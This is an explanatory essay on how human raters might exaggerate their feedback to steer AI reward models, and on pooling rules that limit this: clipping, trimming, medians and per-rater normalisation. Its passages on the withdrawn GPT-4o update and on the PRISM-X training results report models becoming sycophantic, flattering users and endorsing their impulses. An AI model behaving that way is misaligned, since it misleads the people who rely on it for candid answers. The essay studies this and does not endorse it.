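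A single rater has less power when the developers pool all the choices. Suppose 1,000 raters compare answers that differ only in their use of bullet points, and 999 of them choose at random. One rater who always picks the bullet points raises their share from 50% to 50.05%. If each rater makes 100 comparisons, the random choices typically move the share by about three times as much. Fifty raters who always pick the bullet points would raise the share to 52.5%, which gives a fitted reward gap of about 0.1. With a weak enough penalty, that gap could noticeably change the system's style, though the other raters wouldn't mind unless the bullet points made the answers worse in some way they cared about.

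Indifference of this kind may be common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that raters' choices often do not represent a real preference. When most raters comparing two answers are in effect guessing, their choices roughly cancel out, and the few with a preference or a strategy decide which answer scores higher.

### The price of a strategyproof method

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also proves that, with k raters, any method that prevents manipulation altogether can, in the worst case, give the group only 1/k of the benefit of the best possible system.

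The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with a feature of its own, and each voter becomes a rater whose weights follow the voter's ranking. A strategyproof way of training the system would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. (A rule that involves chance can only be a mixture of these.)

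Suppose there are 100 raters and the method always follows the first, who values X at 1 and Y at 0.99. The other 99 value Y at 1 and X at almost nothing. The method chooses X, for a total benefit of about 1, although Y would have provided almost 100. A method that always chooses between the same two answers does even worse if nobody values either.

The paper's median-based method gets around the theorem partly by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently.

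The 1/k figure is a worst case, and a method that raters could manipulate may do much better if few of them try. On one dataset, Hossain and Shah found that least squares fit better than a strategyproof alternative when only a small share of people were strategic, but usually no better when everyone was.

Some researchers keep the averaging and try to change the raters' incentives. Several have designed payments that make honest feedback worthwhile, and Hao and Duan proposed in 2024 to adjust each rater's weight over time so that accurate raters count for more. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that most of this work assumes professional raters under contract. Its own method is meant for feedback from unvetted users. It shows each user answers from two AI models, one known to be better, and weights the user's feedback according to their choices.

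This should reduce the influence of careless users. But it could also penalise someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style. A strategic user who usually picks the better model's answer would keep most of their weight for the few comparisons they want to distort.

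## Whether people who rate AI answers behave this way

Fitting a reward model can give raters a reason to exaggerate, but only if they have some idea of how developers pool their feedback, care what the resulting model does, and lose almost nothing by exaggerating. Exaggeration is also more likely if they can see the result and adjust, since laboratory participants exaggerated more after seeing earlier results.

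The table checks whether these conditions hold for three groups whose feedback can shape a model. The answers are based mainly on how organisers collect the feedback, not on surveys of the people who give it.

| | Paid raters with written guidelines | Users who click thumbs up or down | Members of the public in a consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they know how their feedback is pooled? | Probably not in detail | They can learn that clicks count, but not how much | Only if the organisers explain it |
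| Do they care about the resulting model? | Little in the job depends on it | Yes, though a click may concern only one answer | Often, if the result will affect them |
| Can they exaggerate at no cost? | No, because unusual ratings can cost them work | Yes | Yes |
| Can they see the result and adjust? | Rarely | They see new versions, but not the effect of their clicks | Only if the consultation has several rounds |

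### Paid raters

The chip company Nvidia has published several sets of ratings under the name HelpSteer. For one of them, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters hired through the company Scale AI scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the answer, and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed best. Scale AI also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Altogether, Scale AI and the researchers discarded about half of the ratings.

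Under these rules, a rater who exaggerates can lose their job. The model with a cost of misreporting suggests that even a much smaller risk would be enough to stop someone whose weight is tiny from exaggerating. A rater who worries about being removed might do better to guess what the others will say, which pulls reports together instead of towards the endpoints.

The rules still leave some room for exaggeration. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters compare two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. They kept the three closest reports for each pair of answers, discarded the pair if those reports were more than two points apart, and rounded the average. Suppose two raters report 1, and a third who agrees with them reports 3. The average is 1.67, so the label becomes 2 instead of 1.

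If the other two had reported −1, a report of 3 would be four points from theirs, and with only three raters the pair of answers would be dropped. So one strategic rater can strengthen a label or get a pair removed, but can't reverse a label the other two agree on.

Paid raters also follow someone else's idea of a good answer. In this dataset, the raters who judged computer code had to check whether it contained enough explanatory comments, and everyone had to justify each choice in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 people took part, and the researchers kept three reports for each of about 40,000 pairs, an average of roughly 19 reports per rater. Someone who took the job to change the model would have very little influence on it.

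### Thumbs ratings and the withdrawn update

Users who click thumbs up or down face no such checks. Either click is already the most extreme rating available, so a user can exaggerate only by clicking when they have no strong opinion. Users also have some reason to care how the model behaves, because they use it themselves.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

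OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on thumbs ratings, changed the use of memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI does not give the weight of the thumbs ratings or separate their effect from that of the other changes.

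Each of a million users may contribute only a millionth of the thumbs signal, while the signal itself makes up a large part of the reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings count for 40% of the reward, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.60. If they count for 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The result changes even though no user has behaved differently, and no single user could have affected either outcome.

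The episode shows how strongly pooled feedback can affect a model, but not that users were acting strategically. Someone who clicks thumbs up because a flattering answer pleased them has given an honest report about that answer. The pattern was also hard to see before release. OpenAI's tests on a small number of users looked good, and although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, the company released it.

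### Members of the public

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest public dataset of this kind, which comes from a research project with no power over a model. The researchers recruited and paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and asked them how AI systems should behave. Participants also talked to various AI models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines about what makes an answer good.

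In the survey, participants rated the importance of various qualities, again on a slider. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average score was 54, and the scores formed something close to a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26. The standard deviation would have been about 50 if everyone had reported an endpoint, so endpoint reports clearly did not dominate, even on a question that divided people.

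But this is only a weak test of the theory. The participants were contributing to a dataset. They had not been told that their answers would be averaged, and the answers would not determine how any particular model behaved. People who expect a consultation to decide how their own assistant behaves would have more reason to exaggerate.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the participants back after two years. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. People's preferences about AI behavior therefore seem fairly stable, but this gives little evidence about how they use a slider.

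The follow-up also shows how pooled ratings can affect a model when nobody is known to be manipulating them. The researchers trained versions of a small Llama model on the 2023 ratings. These versions wrote longer answers than versions without that training and scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. Participants gave higher ratings to longer and more sycophantic answers. With length and the other measured traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100. People who honestly rate what they enjoy can therefore move a model in a direction that many of them would regret.

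### How often raters use the ends of the scale

For the HelpSteer sets, the published averages and standard deviations are enough to limit how common endpoint scores can be. Multiply each score by its distance from 4. The product is 0 for scores of 0 and 4, 3 for scores of 1 and 3, and 4 for a score of 2. Its average over all the answers equals

4 × mean − mean² − standard deviation²

Helpfulness scores in the 2024 set have a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 1.27, so the average product of a score's distances from 0 and 4 is about 1.64. If the scores are whole numbers, between 41% and 55% of them must be 1, 2 or 3, and the other 45% to 59% must be 0 or 4. The table shows the same calculation for the 2024 set and for *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier collection of about 37,000 rated answers.

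| Quality | Scores of 0 or 4, 2023 set | Scores of 0 or 4, 2024 set |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 19% to 39% | 45% to 59% |
| Coherence | 43% to 57% | 70% to 78% |
| Verbosity | 3% to 27% | at most 14% |

These figures describe the scores left after filtering, so the raters' original scores may have been more extreme. How often raters chose the ends of the scale depended heavily on the question. They rarely did so for verbosity, so a general habit of giving extreme scores cannot explain the extreme scores on other questions. The many coherence scores at the ends can be explained without exaggeration, since nearly all the answers in the 2024 set were coherent and the average score was 3.64.

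The rise for helpfulness can also be explained without strategy. The answers in the 2024 set came from a wider range of models than those in the 2023 set, and raters scored two answers to each question one after the other, which makes differences in quality easier to notice. Raters who wanted to influence only helpfulness could have produced the same pattern, but the figures give no evidence that they did.

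In the 2025 set, which used a −3 to 3 scale, the combined labels from Scale AI's raters peaked near −2 and 2, while those from another company's raters, at Translated, peaked near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. Translated's raters also worked on different questions, in languages other than English. Those questions may have been easier and so produced smaller differences between the answers. Neither group's labels peaked at the endpoints, though averaging three reports would hide some endpoint reports.

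In PRISM, participants rated answers from 1 to 100 on a slider that didn't show the numbers. Kirk and colleagues found spikes at 1, 50 and 100, which they attribute partly to the slider, since it starts at 50 and dragging it all the way to one side gives 1 or 100. The rest of the distribution was smooth, and most people used more than half of the scale when rating the first answers in a conversation.

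Raters also often choose the ends of a scale when they have little to gain from it. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) reports that when online workers scored documents' relevance to a search on a 0–100 scale, 41% of the scores were exactly 0 or 100. Many documents marked irrelevant in the reference assessments received 100, so some of these extreme scores probably reflect carelessness or misunderstanding. A similar share of endpoints in ratings of AI answers would therefore be poor evidence that raters were exaggerating strategically.

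### Telling strategy from style and self-selection

Answering style is a person's habitual way of using a scale, whatever they are rating. PRISM contains some evidence of it because different people occasionally rated identical answers to the same question. In 40 such cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people rated the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and gave it scores from 21 to 100. They seem to have had little reason to try to steer a model by rating a greeting.

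When one person rated the same answer twice, the two scores differed by only 5.8 points on average, and by a point or less in half the pairs. People therefore seem to use the slider consistently, at least for a short time. Nearly all these repeats came from a single turn of a conversation, so we can't tell from them whether a person's style lasts for months. Kirk and colleagues also point out that someone who always gives low scores may be a harsh marker or may be badly served by the models. The two explanations can't be told apart in their data, which matters for any attempt to correct for answering style.

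Self-selection can produce extreme data even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose 1,000 users read an answer. 700 are mildly satisfied and 1% of them click thumbs up, 200 are delighted and 20% of them click thumbs up, and 100 are annoyed and 30% of them click thumbs down. The developers receive 47 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, an approval rate of 61%, although 90% of the readers were satisfied and every click was honest.

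Who takes part also affects comparisons between models. In PRISM, one model dropped seven places in the ranking when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. Enthusiasts who answer a consultation in large numbers could similarly shift its result without misreporting anything.

Strategy, style and self-selection can produce identical data but call for different corrections. Suppose 60% of the scores are 1 and 40% are 0. If everyone is strategic and has reached equilibrium, the average honest opinion lies between 0.36 and 0.84. If everyone rounds their opinion to the nearer end, it lies between 0.30 and 0.80. If the scores are honest but only a tenth of the population answered, the population's average opinion lies between 0.06 and 0.96.

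An experiment could distinguish strategic exaggeration from a fixed rating style by changing what raters expect the average to be. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 0.6, and the organisers tell some raters that the current average is 0.4 and others that it is 0.8. A strategic rater would report 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Someone with a fixed style would report the same number in both, and someone who follows the crowd would move towards the announced average. The organisers could also tell half the raters that they will use the median, as Puppe and Rollmann did with their campus vote.

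There appears to be no published experiment of this kind with people who rate AI answers, and no estimate of how many of them exaggerate to change a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that raters want to influence the final model and works out the possible consequences, but it doesn't test whether real raters behave this way. It also cites research on methods that withstand deliberate corruption of feedback, a different problem from ordinary raters exaggerating their own preferences.

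PRISM and the HelpSteer datasets can't show whether raters exaggerate in this way, because they record people's scores but not what those people expected the pooled result to be. Even less is public about thumbs ratings. OpenAI's account omits what share of users click, how often the same people do so, and whether any of them acted together.

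## Clipping, trimming and medians

Developers who can't tell whether raters are exaggerating can still choose a pooling rule that limits the damage if they are. The obvious options reduce the influence of extreme reports. Clipping moves any report beyond a set limit back to that limit, trimming drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging, and a median uses only the middle of the sorted list.

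### Clipping reports to a narrower band

Suppose the organisers count any report below a as a, and any report above b as b. People who want a higher result now report b, and people who want a lower one report a. Clipping doesn't weaken the incentive to exaggerate between these limits, because a small change in a report there still moves the result as much as it did before. Li and colleagues prove their equilibrium result for an interval with any two endpoints, and allow ideal points outside it.

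In a large group with equal weights, a share 1 − F(y) of people report b and the rest report a, so the result solves

y = a + (b − a) × (1 − F(y))

In the population with F(y) = √y, clipping reports to the range 0.2 to 0.8 gives a strategic average of 0.414. The honest average is 0.333 and the strategic average without clipping is 0.382, so clipping makes the distortion about two thirds larger.

The band moves every extreme report by 0.2, but more people report low than high. Raising the reports of 62% of people from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.124 to the average, while lowering the other 38% from 1 to 0.8 removes only 0.076. Some people who reported high then find the average too high and switch to the low report, and the average settles at 0.414. Among the five people choosing an answer length, the same band raises the strategic result from 0.40 to 0.44.

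Clipping also distorts honest reports. If everyone in the large population reported their ideal point, clipping the reports to the same band would raise the average to 0.383, because far more people want less than 0.2 than want more than 0.8.

Limiting votes to a band that suits the population can do better. Renault and Trannoy suggest limiting the possible votes when average opinion is close to one end of the scale, as Italy, Portugal and Spain did with their earmarked taxes. With no floor and a cap of about 0.79, the strategic result in this population would equal the honest average. But the designer needs to know the distribution of ideal points to find that cap, and could use the same distribution to calculate the honest average without asking anyone.

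Clipping does limit how much any one report can move the average. Suppose a form asks for an answer length in words and sets no upper limit. In a group of 100, one person who types 1,000,000 adds 10,000 words to the average. If the organisers clip entries at 1,000, the same person adds at most 10. Without any limit, two people who want different lengths would have no equilibrium, because each could always respond to the other with a more extreme report. Clipping also limits coordinated groups. If 100 people in a group of 10,000 coordinate their reports, they can move the average by at most a hundredth of the width of the allowed range.

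### Why people still exaggerate under a trimmed mean

Dropping extreme reports can remove a person's reason to exaggerate when everyone else is honest. Suppose the five people choosing an answer length report honestly and the rule drops the highest and lowest reports. The remaining reports, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.45, average 0.23. The person at 0.50 would gain nothing by reporting 1 instead, because the rule drops their report either way.

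But the person at 0.45 can gain by reporting 1. The rule drops the 1 and keeps the 0.50, which raises the result to 0.25. A dropped report can therefore still affect the result by keeping another report in the average. Now the person at 0.50 has a reason to report 1 as well, since the rule drops only one of the two 1s, and this raises the result to 0.42. The other three respond by reporting 0, which lowers it to 0.33.

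Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, find the equilibrium for any amount of trimming. Any report that all five people share is a Nash equilibrium, as it was under the median rule, so Nash equilibrium alone predicts almost nothing here. They therefore look for reports that no group could gain by changing together. They find that such an equilibrium always exists and that its result is unique. Unless the rule drops everything except the median, everyone who wants more than the result reports 1 and everyone who wants less reports 0.

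Suppose the rule drops k reports at each end, and j of the n people report 1 while the rest report 0. The average then covers n − 2k reports, of which j − k are 1s. So the extra numbers in the median formula change from j/n to

(j − k) / (n − 2k)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. For five people and k = 1, the extra numbers are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 instead of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With k = 2 they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which cancel out and leave the ordinary median.

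Louis and colleagues prove that dropping more reports moves the strategic result closer to the median ideal point and further from the middle of the scale. There is no such pattern with honest reports. In one of their examples, where the ideal points are 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, the honest results are 0.332 for the mean, 0.22 when the rule drops one report at each end, and 0.3 for the median. The strategic results are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.3, respectively.

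For a large group, the same reasoning gives y = (1 − F(y) − q) / (1 − 2q) when the rule drops a share q of the reports at each end. The table shows the results for the population with F(y) = √y, where honest reports would average 0.333.

| Share dropped at each end | Result with honest reports | Result with strategic reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.382 |
| 10% | 0.303 | 0.367 |
| 25% | 0.271 | 0.338 |
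| 40% | 0.253 | 0.293 |
| All but the median | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Dropping a quarter of the reports at each end, as the former bank lending benchmark LIBOR did, brings the average of the strategic reports close to the honest average. That works here only because the honest average happens to lie between the median and the strategic mean. In the earlier example of the two kinds of school, the strategic mean already gives the smaller group's schools the honest 40%, and the same trimming would cut their share to 30%.

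### Trimming in the laboratory

Louis and colleagues tested three rules with 135 students at the University of Cyprus: the mean, the "Olympic mean", which drops the highest and lowest votes, and the median. Each student used only one rule, for about 80 rounds, in groups of five that changed every round. Everyone received an ideal point between 1 and 100, which the rest of the group could see, and earned 100 points minus the distance between the result and that ideal point. Each round lasted about 20 seconds, during which the screen showed everyone's current votes and the result they would produce.

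The researchers chose sets of ideal points for which the rules should give different results. The table shows average distances in points on the scale.

| Distance | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the result to the equilibrium prediction | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| From the result to the prediction for honest votes | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| From the result to the median ideal point | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
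| From the result to the average ideal point | 8.45 | 8.21 | 11.24 |
| From a vote to the voter's ideal point | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |

Under both averaging rules, most votes were at an endpoint. Louis and colleagues estimate that the results were a blend of the equilibrium prediction, with a weight of 77%, and the honest one, with a weight of 23%. The Olympic mean, which drops one vote at each end, hardly changed how far votes were from ideal points, and the difference could be due to chance. Students with the most extreme ideal points in their group voted a little more honestly under the Olympic mean, as the example of the person at 0.50 would suggest.

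The Olympic mean moved results towards the median ideal point, as the theory predicts, but no closer to the average ideal point. The median rule moved them further from the average. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raises the average payoff and lowers the smallest one. The rise in the average makes sense because payoffs fell in proportion to distance, and the median minimises total distance.

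The students knew everyone's ideal point and could watch the votes come in. Louis and colleagues note that people in large groups usually can do neither, and may not know how the organisers combine the votes.

### Trimming on the ski slopes

Professional judges may respond differently. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, a run's final score was the average of five judges' scores. From then on, panels had six or occasionally seven judges, and the organisers dropped the highest and lowest scores. The data cover 29,383 scores from 55 judges, some of whom scored athletes from their own country.

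Before the change, judges scored compatriots 0.365 points higher than the rest of the panel did for the same run. After it, the difference was 0.125 points, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Judges also gave compatriots the highest score on the panel less often. In men's competitions, they did so 28.1% of the time before the change and 19.4% afterwards, compared with the 20% and 16.7% expected from unbiased judges.

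The evidence is weaker than Krumer and colleagues suggest when they conclude that trimming made the judges more sincere. The 0.24-point fall in favouritism is not statistically significant when they pool all the data. It is significant in men's finals, where favouritism fell from 0.635 to 0.105 points, but in women's finals favouritism barely changed, from 0.477 to 0.468.

Krumer and colleagues calculate that the larger panels could account for a reduction of at most 20%, compared with the 66% they found. From the 2019/20 season, officials also had an automatic alert that flagged large gaps between judges' scores, which could have discouraged favouritism by itself.

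If trimming did help, reputation is a likely reason. A judge who wants to favour a compatriot should still give the highest score, because if it is dropped, the next-highest score stays in the average instead of being dropped itself. But the published results mark the dropped scores, so everyone can see who gave them. In the model with a cost of misreporting, this raises the cost without removing the gain. Reputation would do little on an anonymous rating form. It also matters only if the judges share a standard, so that an outlying score looks like bias. Someone who wants unusually long answers may just have unusual taste.

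### Medians with fixed extra values

The median is the only rule Louis and colleagues tested that eliminates the incentive to exaggerate. It belongs to Moulin's family of strategyproof rules, which take the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed values.

No one gains by misreporting. When everything in the list except one person's report is fixed, the remaining numbers have two middle values, a lower and an upper one. If the person's report is between them, it becomes the result. If it is below the lower value or above the upper one, the result is whichever of the two is nearer. The person can therefore get any result between the two, and an honest report produces the one closest to their ideal point. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) uses this argument for a rule that adds two fixed reports of 0 to five real ones. For the five people choosing an answer length, that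 rule would give 0.10 instead of the ordinary median of 0.15.

Under the mean, a person can also choose from a range of results, but they have to move their report by 0.05 / w to move the result by 0.05. Under these medians, when a person's report affects the result, the result equals that report, so they don't need to scale it up to get the result they want.

As the equilibrium formula showed, the median of the honest reports and the extra values 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n equals the mean of the strategic reports, which is 0.40 for the group of five. The person at 0.15 would like a lower result, but the two middle values of the other eight numbers are 0.40 and 0.45, so they can't bring the median below 0.40.

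These values are the only ones that agree with the mean when everyone's ideal point is 0 or 1. If j people report 1 and the rest report 0, the median of the combined list is the j-th extra value, so that value must be j/n to match the mean. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021) calls this rule the Uniform Phantom mechanism and proves that, among strategyproof rules that meet certain standards of proportional fairness, it has the best guarantee on people's total distance from the result.

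The earlier bounds on strategic results imply that the rule's result differs from the honest mean by at most a quarter of the scale. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) shows that, with an even number of people, no continuous and truthful rule that treats all people alike and all options alike can guarantee a smaller gap.

With two options, this is easy to check within Moulin's family. If a rule treats both ends of the scale alike, its extra values are symmetric around 0.5. With an even number of people, the number of extra values is odd, so the middle one must be exactly 0.5. If half the people want 0 and half want 0.5, the median of the list is then 0.5 wherever the other extra values are, while the mean of what people want is 0.25.

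With more than two options, the medians for each option can add up to more or less than the budget. Suppose two people divide 100 euros among three projects, and one wants 50, 50 and 0 while the other wants 50, 0 and 50. If one extra value of 50 is added for each project, every median is 50 and the total is 150 euros. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) studies rules that move all the extra values together until the medians add up to the budget. The unavoidable gap also grows with the number of options. By the formula in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, the share of the money that goes to the wrong place in the worst case is a quarter with two options, a third with three and 45% with ten.

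Whether the Uniform Phantom rule improves on the mean depends on who would have exaggerated. In the population with F(y) = √y, the honest average is 1/3 and the rule gives 0.382. If only people who want a higher outcome exaggerate under the mean, the result is 0.436, so the rule protects those who would have stayed honest. But if a random 7% exaggerate, the mean gives about 0.339, which is closer to the honest average than the rule's result.

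### A median for reward models

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the median to AI training with a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable.) The method has five steps:

1. Each rater makes pairwise comparisons, and the developers fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to that rater's choices. This gives the rater a weight for each feature of an answer, such as detail or warmth.
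2. Around each rater's weights, they draw a region that very probably contains the true ones. The region shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
3. They take one set of weights from each rater's region and find the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. They score each possible version of the AI system by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it. This is the pessimistic part.
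5. They choose the version with the highest such score.

In the earlier worst case, one of 11 raters won by pretending to love bullet points, while the other ten were indifferent to them. Taking the median instead of the mean prevents this, because the median of ten zeros and a 1 is 0.

The paper proves that if the developers knew every rater's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be a best response, assuming the system can set each feature independently anywhere between a lowest and a highest level. The best system then sets each feature to its highest level if the median weight is positive and to its lowest if it is negative, so only the sign of the median matters. If the median weight on warmth is negative, a rater who likes warmth can't make it positive by misreporting. The rater's honest weight is already above the median, so reporting a larger one changes nothing, and reporting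 a negative one can only lower the median.

In practice the developers have to estimate the weights, and estimation errors can flip the sign of a median close to zero. The paper shows that lying can gain a rater at most roughly a constant times κ × √(d / n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how well those comparisons cover everything the system might do. Collecting four times as many comparisons per rater halves this limit. Ordinary guarantees need data only about the best version of the system, but this one needs data about every version, because a liar might steer training towards any of them.

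The paper also limits how far the chosen system falls short of the best one for the average of k raters. Apart from constants and coverage, the limit is

√(d / k) + k × √(d / n)

As more raters take part, the first part shrinks but the second part grows, so each rater has to make many more comparisons. With ten features and 100 raters, bringing the second part down to 0.1 would take about ten million comparisons from each rater. Nvidia's 2025 raters averaged about 19 reports each. The formula is an upper limit, and the method may do much better in practice, but the formula gives no useful guarantee for data like Nvidia's.

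The proof of the first part also assumes that the median of many raters' weights approaches their mean, which is true only if the two are equal in the population. They can differ when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give warmth a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34, so the best system for the average rater is as warm as possible. The median is −0.1, so the method makes the system as cold as possible, and adding more raters doesn't help.

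The method also assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A neural reward model has no such list of features to take medians over.

### The geometric median

The geometric median is another way to extend the median to several dials, besides taking the median of each feature separately. It is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reports. Each report pulls the result towards itself with the same force at any distance, so moving a report further away in the same direction has no effect. On a single dial, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

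With two dials, a person can still gain by changing the direction of their pull on the result. Suppose 100 people choose the length and formality of an assistant's answers. Forty-five want the shortest answers and 45 want the longest, all with medium formality. Five want the lowest formality and five want the highest, all with medium length. The geometric median is 0.5, or medium, on both dials.

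Now someone joins who wants 1 on both. If they report this honestly, the result moves to about 0.534 for length and 0.504 for formality, because the 90 people hold formality in place much more firmly than the ten hold length. The newcomer can do better by understating their wish for formality. If they report 1 for length and only 0.55 for formality, nearly all their pull goes toward length, which is easier to move, and the result becomes about 0.550 and 0.501, closer to what they want.

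### What a median ignores

All these medians depend only on which side of a possible result people are on, not on how far away they are. In the warmth example, the result would stay the same even if the 40% cared a hundred times as much as the 60%. Someone who chose the mean so that a strongly held minority view would count for more loses that benefit by switching to one of these medians.

However, this loss occurs only if people would have reported honestly under the mean. If everyone exaggerates fully, the mean also reflects only how many people are on each side.

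Pairwise comparisons involve a similar trade-off, since raters show a mild preference by choosing less consistently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if raters always choose their preferred answer, so that they can misreport only the direction of a choice, standard training approaches a strategyproof form of issue-by-issue voting. In the earlier example of 60 mild and 40 strong raters, the mild majority then wins. The result doesn't cover every aim a rater might have. In the example with answers X, Y and Z, the largest group gained by reversing a choice because it cared only about which answer scored highest.

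When the reports are estimates of a fact, a median can lose accuracy even if everyone is honest. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that repeatedly asks workers how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. If the platform always uses the median, the gap between its average loss and that of the most accurate worker does not shrink to zero, however many rounds it runs. The middle report often comes from a less accurate worker, and the platform cannot learn whose reports are best by using the median alone.

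## Rescaling or ranking each rater's scores

Raters often use the same scale differently. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same 148 team submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 for the harshest rater to 5.36 for the most lenient. Per-rater normalisation removes such differences before the organisers pool the scores. It also changes what a rater can achieve by exaggerating, because it restricts the sets of scores that can enter the average.

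### How the allowed reports determine the best one

Suppose a rater scores several answers and the developers average all the raters' scores for each answer. Call the rater's gain when an answer's average rises by one point their stake in that answer. The stake is negative if they want the average to fall. In a large group, one rater moves each average so little that their stakes stay practically constant, so their total gain is

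weight × (sum of stake × score over all the answers)

Li and colleagues show that in this linear case a rater's best report is the allowed report that makes the sum largest, whatever the other raters do. For a rater whose stakes in two answers are 3 and 4, the table compares the best scores with scores in the honest proportion of 3 to 4.

| Limit on the two scores | Best scores | Sum with the best scores | Sum with honest proportions |
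|---|---|---|---|
| Each between 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 7 | 6.25 |
| They add up to 1 | 0 and 1 | 4 | 3.57 |
| Their squares add up to 1 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 5 | 5 |

If each score has its own limit, the rater pushes both scores to the endpoint, as with separate caps on feature weights. If the scores must add up to a fixed total, each point on the second answer earns 4 and each point on the first earns 3, so the rater gives all the points to the second, as in cumulative voting.

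Under a limit on the sum of squares, raising a score uses more of the limit the larger the score already is. With stakes of 3 and 4, a rater who starts with scores of 0 and 1 can raise the first to 0.1 by lowering the second only to 0.995, which increases the stake-weighted sum from 4 to 4.28. Each further rise in the first score requires a larger cut in the second. At 0.6 and 0.8, a small rise in the first requires a cut about three-quarters as large in the second, so the gain and loss cancel and no further shift helps. Scores in proportion to the stakes are therefore best.

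### Z-scores

The most common normalisation converts each score into a z-score:

z = (score − the rater's mean score) / the standard deviation of the rater's scores

If a rater scores m answers, their z-scores add up to 0 and the squares of their z-scores add up to m, whatever limits the form sets. (The squares add up to m − 1 if the software divides by m − 1 when it calculates the standard deviation.) The rater's best z-scores are proportional to their stake in each answer minus their average stake.

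Honest scores produce exactly these z-scores if the rater's stake in each answer is proportional to how much better than average they think it is. Suppose a rater thinks five answers deserve 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so their stakes are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If the developers average the raw scores, the sum of stake times score is 0.10 for honest scores and 0.30 for the endpoint scores 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. If they average z-scores instead, honest scores give 0.707 and the endpoint scores only 0.671.

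Spreading all the scores out evenly, to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, gives the same z-scores as the honest report, so the rater gains nothing by it and does no harm. The endpoint scores do lose information, because they no longer show that the rater preferred the fifth answer to the fourth.

The incentive to report honestly comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If the developers only subtract each rater's mean, the endpoint scores in this example still triple the rater's gain. Subtracting means can also be unnecessary for its original purpose. In *Too Late to Prune*, it left the teams' scores unchanged because every rater had scored every submission, so the harsh rater had lowered every team's score equally.

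### A rater who cares about one answer

The result for z-scores fails when some answers matter to the rater much more than others. Suppose a campaigner wants to promote one answer among m and doesn't care about the rest. They give it 1 and everything else 0. Their mean score is 1/m and their standard deviation is √(m − 1) / m, so the favourite's z-score is

(1 − 1/m) / (√(m − 1) / m) = √(m − 1)

The favourite's z-score is then 3 for 10 answers and about 10 for 100. No other set of scores can make it higher, because the remaining z-scores must add up to minus the favourite's, and they use up the least of the fixed sum of squares when they are all equal.

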